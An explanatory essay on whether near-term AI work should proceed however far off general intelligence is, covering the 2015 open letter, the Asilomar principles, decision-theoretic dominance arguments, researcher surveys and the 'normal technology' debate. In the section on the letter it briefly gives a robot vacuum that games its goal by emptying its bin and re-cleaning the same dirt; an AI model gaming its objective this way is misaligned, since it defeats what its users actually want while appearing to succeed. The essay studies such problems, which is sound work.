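# Whether near-term AI work should proceed however far away true machine intelligence is

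## What is being argued about, and how the question arose

Many AI researchers hold that careful, useful work on today's systems is worth doing whether machines with general intelligence are near, distant or impossible. Critics reply that this uses moral language in place of evidence. Suppose a hospital team is building software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans and moves the urgent ones to the top of the radiologist's list. At a funding meeting, someone asks whether the team's plans depend on when general intelligence arrives. If a machine that can do nearly everything a doctor does is five years off, the software may be obsolete soon after it reaches the wards, but if such a machine is a century off, hospitals could rely on the software and its successors for decades. The team leader answers that the timing makes no difference, because the software helps people who are having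 strokes now and the team tests it carefully.

The answer may well be right for this particular tool, but it combines several claims, and some need far more support than others.

### The terms

Near-term AI work means research and engineering on AI systems that exist or that people could build within a few years. It includes both the stroke software and a company's next large language model, because the definition depends on how soon a system could exist, however broad its purpose. People who defend near-term work often have something like the stroke software in mind, and their arguments may not apply to the language model.

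Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine's ability to do virtually all the mental work people can do. "True machine intelligence" is a looser name for it. Researchers dispute the definition. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) describes a long-term goal of systems that learn with human-like breadth and "surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks". A machine could meet that description without being able to do virtually all the mental work people can. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020), draws a rougher distinction between "technical AI", which automates particular tasks very well but has limited powers of learning or reasoning, and "general AI", which aims at a generally intelligent agent.

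Distance here means the time until somebody builds a general intelligence. Nobody knows how long that will be, so a forecast is best stated as probabilities over a range of dates. A forecaster might give a 10% chance that it happens within five years, a 50% chance that it happens within thirty, and some chance that it never happens. In conversation, people tend to shorten this to "it's far away", which leaves out the 10% chance that it happens soon. The stroke team can probably do without that detail, but somebody deciding whether to start safety research needs it.

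The slogan also depends on a few adjectives, including "incremental." Incremental work proceeds in small steps, each useful in itself, so that the builders can check one before they take the next. Steps can be incremental in this sense without adding up to general intelligence, though it is easy to assume that they do. The stroke software is plainly an advance in stroke care, but calling it incremental doesn't settle whether it is also a step toward AGI.

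Work is beneficial if it leaves the people it affects better off than they would otherwise have been. This definition leaves open which people count and by whose measure they are better off. A scanner program that catches more strokes may also send healthy patients for tests they did not need. Conn (2017), in *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, asked several experts about the word. The philosopher Patrick Lin found its meaning unclear and said that one can rarely benefit everybody. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, liked the word because whoever uses it has to say who benefits. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence noted in its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025) that moral philosophers still contest what "beneficial" means.

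"Responsible" can describe conduct, such as testing before release and being candid about errors, or it can mean answerable for what happens afterwards. The psychologist Joshua Greene used the second sense when he told Conn that toolmakers may not leave it to others to decide whether their tools do good or ill. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the same point with the example of a civil engineer who designs a bridge and lets somebody else worry about whether it stays up. Müller is warier of the word, which he counts with "beneficial" among the good-will slogans that fill government and industry reports. He also warns of "ethics washing", where an organisation talks about ethics to protect its image without changing what it does.

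### Four claims under one slogan

The team leader's answer can be generalised into the "regardless" claim, which is that near-term AI work should continue however far away true machine intelligence is. People who say something like this may mean any of four things.

They may mean that the work is permitted, so the stroke team does nothing wrong by building its software, however near or far AGI is. This permission claim is modest, but it fails if the software harms patients, and it is harder to defend if the work helps to bring about something dangerous.

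People who say near-term AI work should proceed may mean that the work is a duty, so that holding back would be a moral failing. Benefits alone do not establish this, since the same people and money might save more lives by other means, such as faster ambulances. "Duty" could also mean either a duty to take up AI work or a duty of those already doing it to do it well. The second is much easier to defend, but it gives nobody a reason to enter the field.

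They may mean that near-term work deserves priority over long-term concerns when funders and researchers divide up money and attention. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, gave the best-known version of this view when he compared worry about superhuman AI to worry about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Of the four claims, this one fits the word "regardless" least well, because it depends heavily on the belief that the long-term problem is far off and weakens as the distance shrinks.

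The claim can also mean that safety work in particular should start now. The best-known argument for this comes from Russell's 2019 essay *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to begin, because nobody could know beforehand how long a defence would take to build. When to start depends on how the time left compares with the time preparation needs, and both are uncertain. A distant arrival is therefore no reason to delay unless there are also grounds to think that preparation will be quick.

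A duty to do something implies permission to do it, but the claims are otherwise largely independent. A person can believe both that safety research should start today and that companies should not be allowed to build more capable systems. Someone who builds stroke software for a living can also think that long-term safety deserves more money than it gets.

Better diagnosis is a good reason to permit diagnostic tools, but it has no bearing on how much care the long-term risks of AI deserve. People have nonetheless used medical AI to argue against concern about those risks. Russell quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, complaining that gloomy predictions overlook the medical errors AI could prevent. He also quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, who said in an exchange with Elon Musk that to argue against AI is to argue against better diagnosis. Russell replied by asking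 whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity".

### From Turing's remark to the narrow turn

The last sentence of Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* is in the background of this debate. People can see only a short way ahead, Turing wrote, "but we can see plenty there that needs to be done." In context, this was a working scientist's remark about where to begin. Turing had just expressed the hope that machines would one day compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, and was considering two ways to start. One was chess, and the other was to give a machine the best sense organs money can buy and teach it English as one would teach a child. Turing did not know which was right and thought both worth trying.

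So the "plenty" was a list of tasks on the way to general intelligence. Turing had also given a date earlier in the paper, predicting that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a person in typed conversation so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling which was which after five minutes. In the closing remark, he assumes that the work is permitted. He does not impose a duty, rank near concerns above distant ones, or mention safety there.

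Later readers have read more into Turing's remark. Writing as leaders of a long-running Stanford study of AI's effects on society, Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues quote it in *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), just after regretting the split between people who study short-term effects and people who study long-term ones. They consider both critically important, and their ten recommendations range from jobs and disinformation to catastrophic loss of control. They use the remark to support a duty to address both, which amounts to rejecting the priority claim. They may be right, but they need their own reasons because Turing's sentence gives none.

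The field at first aimed as high as Turing had. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, recalls that its main early goal was to build programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans, and that a major shift followed toward "performance programs", which were competent only in a special area. The most prominent of these in the 1980s were expert systems, which apply a large amount of specialist knowledge to a problem. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, thought these systems often succeeded because their focus was narrow.

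Disappointment reinforced the habit. AAAI's report blames over-promising for the field's "winters", the periods when AI fell out of favour, and says that researchers learned from them to avoid speculating about the future. Müller puts the bad years at roughly 1975 to 1995, although that span includes a boom in expert systems, and observes that people in areas such as machine learning often stopped calling their work AI. The expert systems boom also ran on inflated expectations and collapsed, so a narrow aim did not always prevent over-promising.

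Nilsson believed in 1995 that AI research was about to return to pursuing general competence, using specialised programs as tools. Most researchers stayed cautious for much longer. Conitzer (2017), in *The AI Debate Must Stay Grounded in Reality*, reported that most of his colleagues were reluctant to speculate about whether and when human-level AI would come, and preferred to make concrete technical progress. They did take seriously the worries that rested on existing capabilities, such as biased algorithms and lost jobs. These researchers were in the habit of setting aside the question of how far away human-level AI was before anyone argued for doing so. Conitzer shared his colleagues' doubts about human-level AI but still wanted the people who worried about it included in the discussion, partly because some of the most surprising recent results had come from researchers who were very optimistic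 about what AI could do.

### The 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles

An earlier panel had already treated the value of safety research as separate from any forecast. The president of AAAI set it up in 2008 to study the long-term future of AI, including loss of human control and possible guidelines for research. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark quote one of its subgroups, which reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid and sustained self-improvement by machines, but still agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable.

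The 2015 open letter took that position to a much larger public. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced it on 11 January 2015 for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. In the short text of the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories ask researchers to make AI systems robust and beneficial as well as more capable, with help from economics, law and philosophy. They end with the early-safety claim that there are "concrete research directions that can be pursued today". They assumed that AI work was permissible, mentioning the possible eradication of disease and poverty and asking nobody to stop or slow down.

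The letter also gives no estimate of how far away true machine intelligence is, and its text never mentions human-level AI. This helps explain how Etzioni and Yann LeCun, who played down the danger from superhuman machines, could sign the same letter as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work had focused on that danger.

The article by Russell and colleagues, which set out the research the letter recommended, is more explicit. Its short-term half covers the labour market, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, and then four engineering problems:

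- verification, or whether the builders built the system right;
- validity, or whether they built the right system;
- security against manipulation by outsiders;
- control, or whether people can still correct the system once it is running.

A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the problem of validity. Told to clean up as much dirt as possible, it repeatedly empties its own bin and cleans up the same dirt. The long-term half of the article applies the same four problems to far more capable systems. This overlap is the strongest argument for starting safety work early, because some of the research would be useful however far away true machine intelligence is.

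For the rest, the three authors rely on a probability. They argue that extra research aimed at very general systems makes sense if the chance of building them in the foreseeable future is "non-negligible", just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. That is a low bar, but it is still a condition, so "regardless" is too strong a word. They close by calling it "the duty of AI researchers" to make sure that AI's future impact is beneficial. They apply this duty to people already in the field and do not argue that anyone else is obliged to join.

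Two years later the institute gathered researchers and industry leaders at Asilomar in California to see whether they shared a view of how to manage AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers distilled a draft from existing reports, surveyed the participants, had small groups rework the wording, and kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) begin with permission on a condition: AI's continued development will offer great opportunities if the principles guide it. Most of what follows concerns how to do the work:

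| Principle | What it asks | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aim research at beneficial, not undirected, intelligence | Duty, for those in the field |
| 2 | Fund research on beneficial use alongside investment in AI | Early safety |
| 5 | Cooperate so that rival teams do not cut corners on safety | Duty, for those in the field |
| 9 | Accept, as designers and builders, a responsibility to shape the moral consequences | Duty, for those in the field |
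| 21 | Plan for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact | Early safety |

None of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles puts near-term work ahead of long-term concerns, but one signatory, Dan Weld of the University of Washington, did so in responding to Principle 19, which advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Weld agreed with the principle as a scientist, but it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon, and so distracted from nearer problems such as job loss. The principle concerns how capable AI might become and gives no dates, so the timing was Weld's own addition. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville drew the opposite lesson from the same principle, arguing that people working on AI safety should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do.

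People could sign these texts in 2015 and 2017 while disagreeing completely about how far away true machine intelligence was. Even in 2025, a survey of mostly academic respondents found widespread doubt that language models would lead to AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. As of December 2026, after a year in which AI systems proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, nobody can simply assume that general intelligence is far away. The Future of Life Institute, which once asked for safety research alongside development, now calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. Anyone who now says that near-term work should go on "regardless" has to defend that view whether general intelligence is a few years away or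 fifty.

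## The argument premise by premise, and what "regardless" requires

Someone who says that near-term AI work should go on whatever the distance to general intelligence needs more than the observation that the work is useful. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Near-term AI work does good on its own account, leaving aside anything it may contribute to general intelligence.
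2. Responsible practice can keep the harms of the work at an acceptable level.
3. Both of these hold whether general intelligence is near or far.
4. Nobody gives up a better use of the same effort by doing the work.
5. So the work should proceed.

A stronger claim needs more of this argument. Showing that near-term work is permissible does not require the premise that the money has no better use, because people may do good work that is not the best open to them. A programmer does nothing wrong by choosing to work on stroke care rather than malaria. Arguing that near-term work should take priority over long-term concerns does require that premise in full, because it implies that the money would not do more good elsewhere. The step to "should" also needs a moral assumption, for instance that people ought to choose the best option open to them when its harms are acceptable.

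### The main objection to each premise

A promising AI system can fail in use, so the claim that near-term work does good has to be proved in use, one system at a time. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a program from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly relying on a diagnosis already made. That clue was missing on the ward, where the program was supposed to give warning beforehand. The claim does have some support, since the same essay reports that when researchers test AI systems with professionals in realistic conditions, people in many occupations benefit, though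 usually modestly.

Critics of the premise about harm doubt that anyone can guarantee responsible practice. Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who chaired the ethics and safety chapter of AAAI's report, ask who is responsible for a system when separate groups built its parts. Their chapter also notes that AI research has rarely gone through ethics review, in which a committee checks a study in advance, as is routine for medical experiments. It describes current methods for aligning AI with human wishes as "extremely brittle". One researcher who answered AAAI's survey complained of students who graduate and do "exactly the opposite of what the world needs right now".

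The objection to the premise that none of this depends on how far away general intelligence is is that the distance changes both the benefits and the harms. The stroke software does less good if general intelligence soon makes it obsolete. The harms of a more capable language model are different if it turns out to be one of the last steps before general intelligence, and building it may make general intelligence arrive sooner.

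Opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up, is a problem for the premise about better uses. An engineer who spends a year on brain scans cannot spend that year on ways of keeping AI under control, and the value of those methods depends on how soon people will need them. Some researchers already think the balance is wrong. In AAAI's survey, 58% of respondents were concerned that AI ethics research lacks resources.

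### "Regardless" as a dominance argument

If somebody should do something regardless of the weather, then it is the better choice whether it rains or stays dry. Decision theorists call this dominance. One option dominates another if it turns out better in every possible state of the world, where a state is a fact that affects the outcome but is not yet known to the person choosing. Dominance is attractive in an argument about AI because it removes the need to forecast when general intelligence will arrive, so people who disagree completely about the date can still agree on what to do.

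The statistician Leonard Savage gave this kind of reasoning its best-known form in his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. He imagined a businessman who is thinking of buying property before a presidential election and believes that the result matters to the deal. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican was. So he should buy now, although he does not know who will win. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. He thought that people accept hardly any other rule of decision so readily, but he also remarked that they can all too seldom settle a decision with it.

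The businessman may still care a great deal about who wins, since the property could be worth twice as much under one president as under the other. The result affects how well he does but not what he should do. Similarly, a defender of the "regardless" claim can accept that the arrival of general intelligence would be the most important event of the century and still maintain that the stroke team should carry on either way.

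The reasoning also relies on the fact that buying the property will not affect the election's outcome. Decision theorists call this condition act-state independence, which means that choosing an option does not change how likely the states of the world are. When the condition fails, simple dominance reasoning can lead to terrible choices.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to have a flu jab, where flu counts as −100 and a sore arm from the needle as −1. Whether or not they are going to catch flu, skipping the jab is better by 1 because it spares them the sore arm. Skipping seems to dominate only because this comparison ignores that the jab makes flu less likely. If the jab cuts the chance of flu from 10% to 4%, its expected value, the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, is −5, with −1 for the arm and −4 for the remaining risk of flu. The expected value of skipping it is −10.

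An election hardly depends on one property deal. But general intelligence, if it comes, will come out of AI research, so people who use a dominance argument about AI research have to show that the work in question has similarly little effect on when general intelligence arrives. They can probably show this for a single hospital's stroke software, but it is much less obvious that they can for the next large model from a leading laboratory.

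### The choice in numbers

A small table shows how the argument is supposed to work. "Near" means that general intelligence arrives before people have safeguards for it, and "far" means that it does not. A machine that arrives in forty years therefore counts as near if the safeguards would have taken fifty. The numbers show how good or bad each outcome is, on an arbitrary scale.

| | Near | Far |
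|---|---|---|
| Proceed with near-term work | −26 | +10 |
| Hold back | −30 | 0 |
| Advantage of proceeding | 4 | 10 |

One way to read the entries is to take the stroke software as an example. If general intelligence is far away, the software helps patients for decades, which is worth 10. If general intelligence is near, the world loses 30 whatever the hospital does, but patients first get a few years of better care, which is worth 4. Proceeding is better in both columns, so it dominates holding back.

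That conclusion doesn't require a probability, but putting one in shows why it holds. If the chance of "near" is 0.2 whichever option people choose, the expected value of proceeding is 0.2 × (−26) + 0.8 × 10 = 2.8, and the expected value of holding back is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 0 = −6. Proceeding is ahead by 8.8. For any other chance p, it is ahead by 4p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 6p, which is never less than 4, so people should proceed whether they are certain that general intelligence is near or certain that it is far. This assumes that p is the same for both options. If proceeding makes "near" more likely, holding back can have the higher expected value.

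Proceeding can also be the better of two options and still be bad. Its expected value is 10 − 36p, which turns negative once the chance of "near" passes about 0.28. At even odds, proceeding comes to −8 and holding back to −15. Somebody who accepted every number in the table and thought the odds were even should continue with the stroke software and also be very worried about the future. People who cite the benefits of medical AI as a reason to be calm about long-term risk are confusing whether proceeding is better than holding back with whether the expected outcome is good.

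The numbers are unmeasured and only illustrate the form of the argument, and changing a single entry can undo the result. Suppose that holding back would make an early arrival less damaging, because fewer banks and power stations would have come to depend on AI, so that the entry changes from −30 to −20. Holding back is now better by 6 if general intelligence is near, while proceeding is still better by 10 if it is far. Proceeding then has the higher expected value only if the chance of "near" is below 0.625, so anyone who accepts the new entry needs a forecast.

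### Options the table leaves out

The table has only two rows, but in practice people could also do different work. Suppose the same engineers spent their time protecting hospitals and power grids against cyberattack. That might do less good than the stroke software if general intelligence is far away but limit the damage if it is near, so its values might be +6 for "far" and −15 for "near". Holding back is the worst option in both columns, but neither kind of work dominates the other. At a 0.2 chance of "near", the stroke software is ahead, with an expected value of 2.8 against 1.8. At 0.4, the protective work is ahead, with −2.4 against −4.4. The two are equal at about 0.27. Proceeding dominated in the original table because the only alternative was to do nothing. When the engineers have another worthwhile use for their time, the best choice can depend on how far away general intelligence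 is.

"Hold back" is also ambiguous about who holds back. If one company stops and its rivals carry on, an early arrival is probably about as likely and about as bad as before, and the −30 in the table fits that case. If all the companies stop together, both the odds and the outcomes may be quite different. The companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each is right that proceeding is better for it whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all stopped.

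Some people who run AI companies seem to see their own position this way. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would favour a slower pace of development, but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible. A company can consistently want everybody to slow down while declining to slow down alone, so governments cannot use a dominance argument that works for one laboratory to decide whether to seek an agreement.

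### What AI researchers think

Many researchers hold views that resemble the "regardless" claim. The most cited figures come from the survey AAAI ran for its March 2025 report, which 475 people answered. As TechSpot reported, 77% of respondents put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23% preferred direct pursuit. 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms were in place, and 82% thought AGI should be publicly owned if private companies develop it. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* quotes the report's summary of these answers, which describes the researchers' approach as "cautious yet forward-moving".

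These answers fit the "regardless" claim less well than they appear to. The 77% were ranking two aims, and someone who wants an acceptable balance of risk and benefit could be building either a scan reader or a frontier language model. The 70% were willing to let research on AGI itself continue, which goes well beyond permitting near-term work. Some respondents may also have had practical reasons for their answer, since RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the majority as people who either did not support a halt or believed nobody could enforce one.

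More importantly, the answers do not show what the same people would have said if they had thought AGI was five years away. Distance may have been on their minds, since 76% of respondents considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. If a researcher is content for the work to continue because AGI looks remote, that view depends on the distance, even if the researcher never mentions it.

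The sample has limits too. About 67% of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research, so the companies that build the largest models supplied a fairly small share of the answers. About 20% were students. By region, 53% came from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies). AAAI's chapter on embodied AI cautions readers about this self-selection. The 77% may therefore describe considerably fewer than 475 people, all of whom answered before the advances of late 2025 and 2026.

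A much larger survey is more informative about the premises that near-term work does good and that its harms are tolerable. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers that 4,260 AI researchers gave in June and July 2024. They found that 87% of the researchers thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, and only 9% thought the risks are greater. In a separate survey of the British public, the corresponding figures were 57% and 28%. Two thirds of the researchers wanted the makers of AI systems to be held responsible for what those systems do once they are in use. The researchers clearly preferred government funding for AI in healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI, so their optimism about AI does not amount to support for every near-term use of it.

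Experts' belief that their field does more good than harm is weak evidence that it does. Researchers know the technology better than the public, but they have chosen to spend their careers on it, and people who thought it harmful would be more likely to have left. The sample in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey adds further uncertainty. They invited about 99,500 people who had published AI papers, and 7,595 started the survey. It was available only in English, 77% of the final sample worked in universities or research organisations, and the team assumes some self-selection.

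The survey also gives some indication that researchers take general intelligence into account when they think about policy. About half (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, though only 5% did so, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable. This is only indirect evidence about distance, because researchers can think AGI is inevitable without thinking it is near.

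In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 1.86, while academics and engineers both averaged close to 3. Those who agreed were treating distance as a reason not to worry, which is the opposite of reasoning "regardless" of it.

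Yet 77% of the same experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. Those experts may have been inconsistent, or they may have thought that an AI catastrophe could happen before general intelligence arrives. In the second case, they held something like the "regardless" view about safety work while rejecting worry about AGI itself.

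### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, offer a much fuller case for treating AI as people have treated earlier technologies. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. A normal technology can still be a major one, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

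Their main step is to separate how fast AI improves from how fast it changes society. They distinguish inventing new methods, such as large language models, from developing products that use them, and both from adoption, when people and firms take up the products. Diffusion, the spread of adoption through society, usually takes decades. Electricity is their leading example. It barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around the production line.

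They find the same slowness wherever mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human within a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because errors on the road can kill people. When they and at least one colleague compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, they found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Ordinary office use was also light. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

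This bears on the "regardless" claim because Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. If they are right, when someone builds a general intelligence matters much less than the decades afterwards, when hospitals, firms and courts work out how to use it. The rapid progress of AI since they wrote does not refute them, although it makes usage figures from 2024 a poor guide to the present. Rapid change across the whole economy would be far stronger evidence against their argument than any new capability.

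The argument is still a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they cannot be certain, describe their picture as the median outcome, and attach no probabilities to it. That is sensible for a forecast, but a dominance argument has to cover unlikely states as well as the median. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, rejects the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to AI progress. It also rejects the idea that people should not prepare for risks that are not immediate enough. If advanced AI did spread quickly, people would not have decades to adjust, and the date of its arrival would matter a great deal.

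Narayanan and Kapoor's policy argument has a similar gap at first. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. This is a reason to expect holding back to do harm if true machine intelligence is far away, but it doesn't show what holding back would achieve if machine intelligence is near.

In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that restricting access to powerful AI would achieve little even against real dangers. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading systems within months. To keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would therefore need more and more control over what people may build and publish. They recall that the United States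 once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. In terms of the table, they are arguing that if general intelligence is near, the entry for holding back should be about as bad as the entry for proceeding. Someone who thinks a few months' delay could be decisive will enter a different number for holding back.

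The later essay also acknowledges a limit to the argument from slow diffusion. An attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption does not protect against misuse. For misuse, the essay relies on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Companies that screen orders for synthetic biology make it harder to build a biological weapon, with or without help from AI. Rewards for reporting software flaws protect a hospital against both human and automated intruders. The Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the original essay, lists a category of measures that help whatever course AI takes. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this adaptability with "the false comfort of prediction" in *AI as Normal Technology*, a guide to their position.

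The case for proceeding "regardless" is stronger for measures like these than for near-term AI work as a whole. They are useful whether general intelligence is near or far, and screening biology orders is unlikely to bring it closer. They still have to compete for money, and somebody has to carry them out. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call governments' record on resilience underwhelming, and blame an American federal government that is bad at the basic work of passing laws, funding programmes and coordinating agencies. Anyone who says AI work can safely go on because society will strengthen its defences is relying on governments to do something they have mostly failed to do so far.

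## The objection that ethics is offered in place of evidence

The core of the evidence objection to the "regardless" claim is that calling work responsible and beneficial does not show that it helps anybody. Critics who raise the objection may be making any of four complaints, and an answer to one may not answer another.

### Four complaints

One complaint is that people treat a worthy aim as a reason to believe a forecast. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, gives an example from research on ageing. He accepts that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But he describes how this question turns into an accusation that anyone who doubts that research will deliver immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder. The doubt was about biology, and a moral accusation does nothing to make the treatment more likely.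 It would be the same mistake to argue that small steps in AI must add up to a beneficial general intelligence because so much good would come of it.

Another complaint is that people use "regardless" to protect a programme from any finding. Suppose a trial shows that the stroke software does not get patients treated any sooner, and the team leader replies that the work was always worth doing regardless. This reply stretches the word's meaning from "whenever general intelligence arrives" to "whatever anybody finds". Cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, has a similar protection. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, recall that in the 1950s Audrey Smith revived some hamsters after 50 to 70 minutes at −5 °C, but had no success with longer freezing. Cryonics companies nonetheless store bodies, or just heads, until science can revive the person. No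 number of years without a revival can refute their promise, because it has no deadline.

People can also discuss an imagined future until it seems likely. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, or about five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020 if they kept improving at a similar rate. But that date depends on what "similar" means. If the speed had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would have reached that of speech, roughly 900 characters a minute, by about 2013. If it had kept rising by the same amount each year, it would have been about 22 letters a minute in 2020. Nordmann observes that the minutes contain neither a claim that the trend would hold nor any questioning of it, so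 readers were given a date without an argument for it.

The remaining complaint is that people use moral words to protect a reputation. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, accused some scientists of exploiting the slogan "knowledge for its own sake" for selfish ends. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, quoted the passage and asked who in computer science he meant. This was a fair question, because an accusation about motives needs evidence too. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, describe a less obvious case in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms. Its most visionary promoters were the first to call for ethical study of the applications they predicted, and the philosophers who responded made those predictions more credible. If a company talks about ethics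 to look good, that is a reason to check its claims independently, but it doesn't show that they are false.

### Why a good aim is not evidence

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. The stroke software may find strokes quickly, but concluding that a hospital ought to buy it requires a further premise about what hospitals should care about. People who treat a worthy aim as evidence reason in the opposite direction, from what ought to happen to what will happen.

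Logicians call this kind of reasoning an argument from consequences, in which someone concludes that a claim is true because it would be good if it were, or false because it would be bad. Consequences are good reasons for doing things. The lives the software would save if it worked are a reason to pay for a trial, but they don't help predict the trial's result.

An aim can still affect what happens. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Nordmann points out that the computer industry used it as a roadmap, which made it roughly self-fulfilling. If many people want general intelligence and spend heavily on it, that is some evidence that it will come sooner. But the evidence is the spending, which a forecaster can count without deciding whether the aim is good.

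A subtler mistake is to argue that beneficial general intelligence must be possible because people have a duty to build it, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If that principle, that "ought" implies "can", holds, people cannot know they have the duty until they know that building it is possible. Moral considerations can properly affect how much evidence to require before acting, which philosophers call the problem of inductive risk, but they cannot supply that evidence.

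### Nordmann's critique of "if and then"

Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, was writing about the hope that nanotechnology would remove people's physical and mental limits. He had no objection to debating the ethics of things people could already do, such as cosmetic surgery. He objected to a pattern of argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Somebody makes a conditional statement about a technology that does not exist. If engineers could link brains directly to machines, for instance, the machines might read people's thoughts.
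2. The speaker turns to the consequence, here the loss of mental privacy, and says that it demands attention now.
3. The discussion continues as if the "if" had been settled. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional".
4. Anyone who declines to take part has to justify that, although nobody has given grounds for expecting the technology.
5. Ethicists spend their limited time on the imagined problem and neglect technologies already in use.

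The "if" can disappear because people treat different things as the same. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan defended human enhancement by saying that agriculture, plumbing and clothes were all attempts to transcend human nature. Nordmann replied that plumbing makes the world easier to live in for people who remain as limited as before, so someone can welcome it without expecting technology to produce a new kind of human being. He also distinguished what the laws of nature allow from what anyone can build. People make a similar mistake when they take a program that reads scans well as a step towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised this inference as the first-step fallacy.

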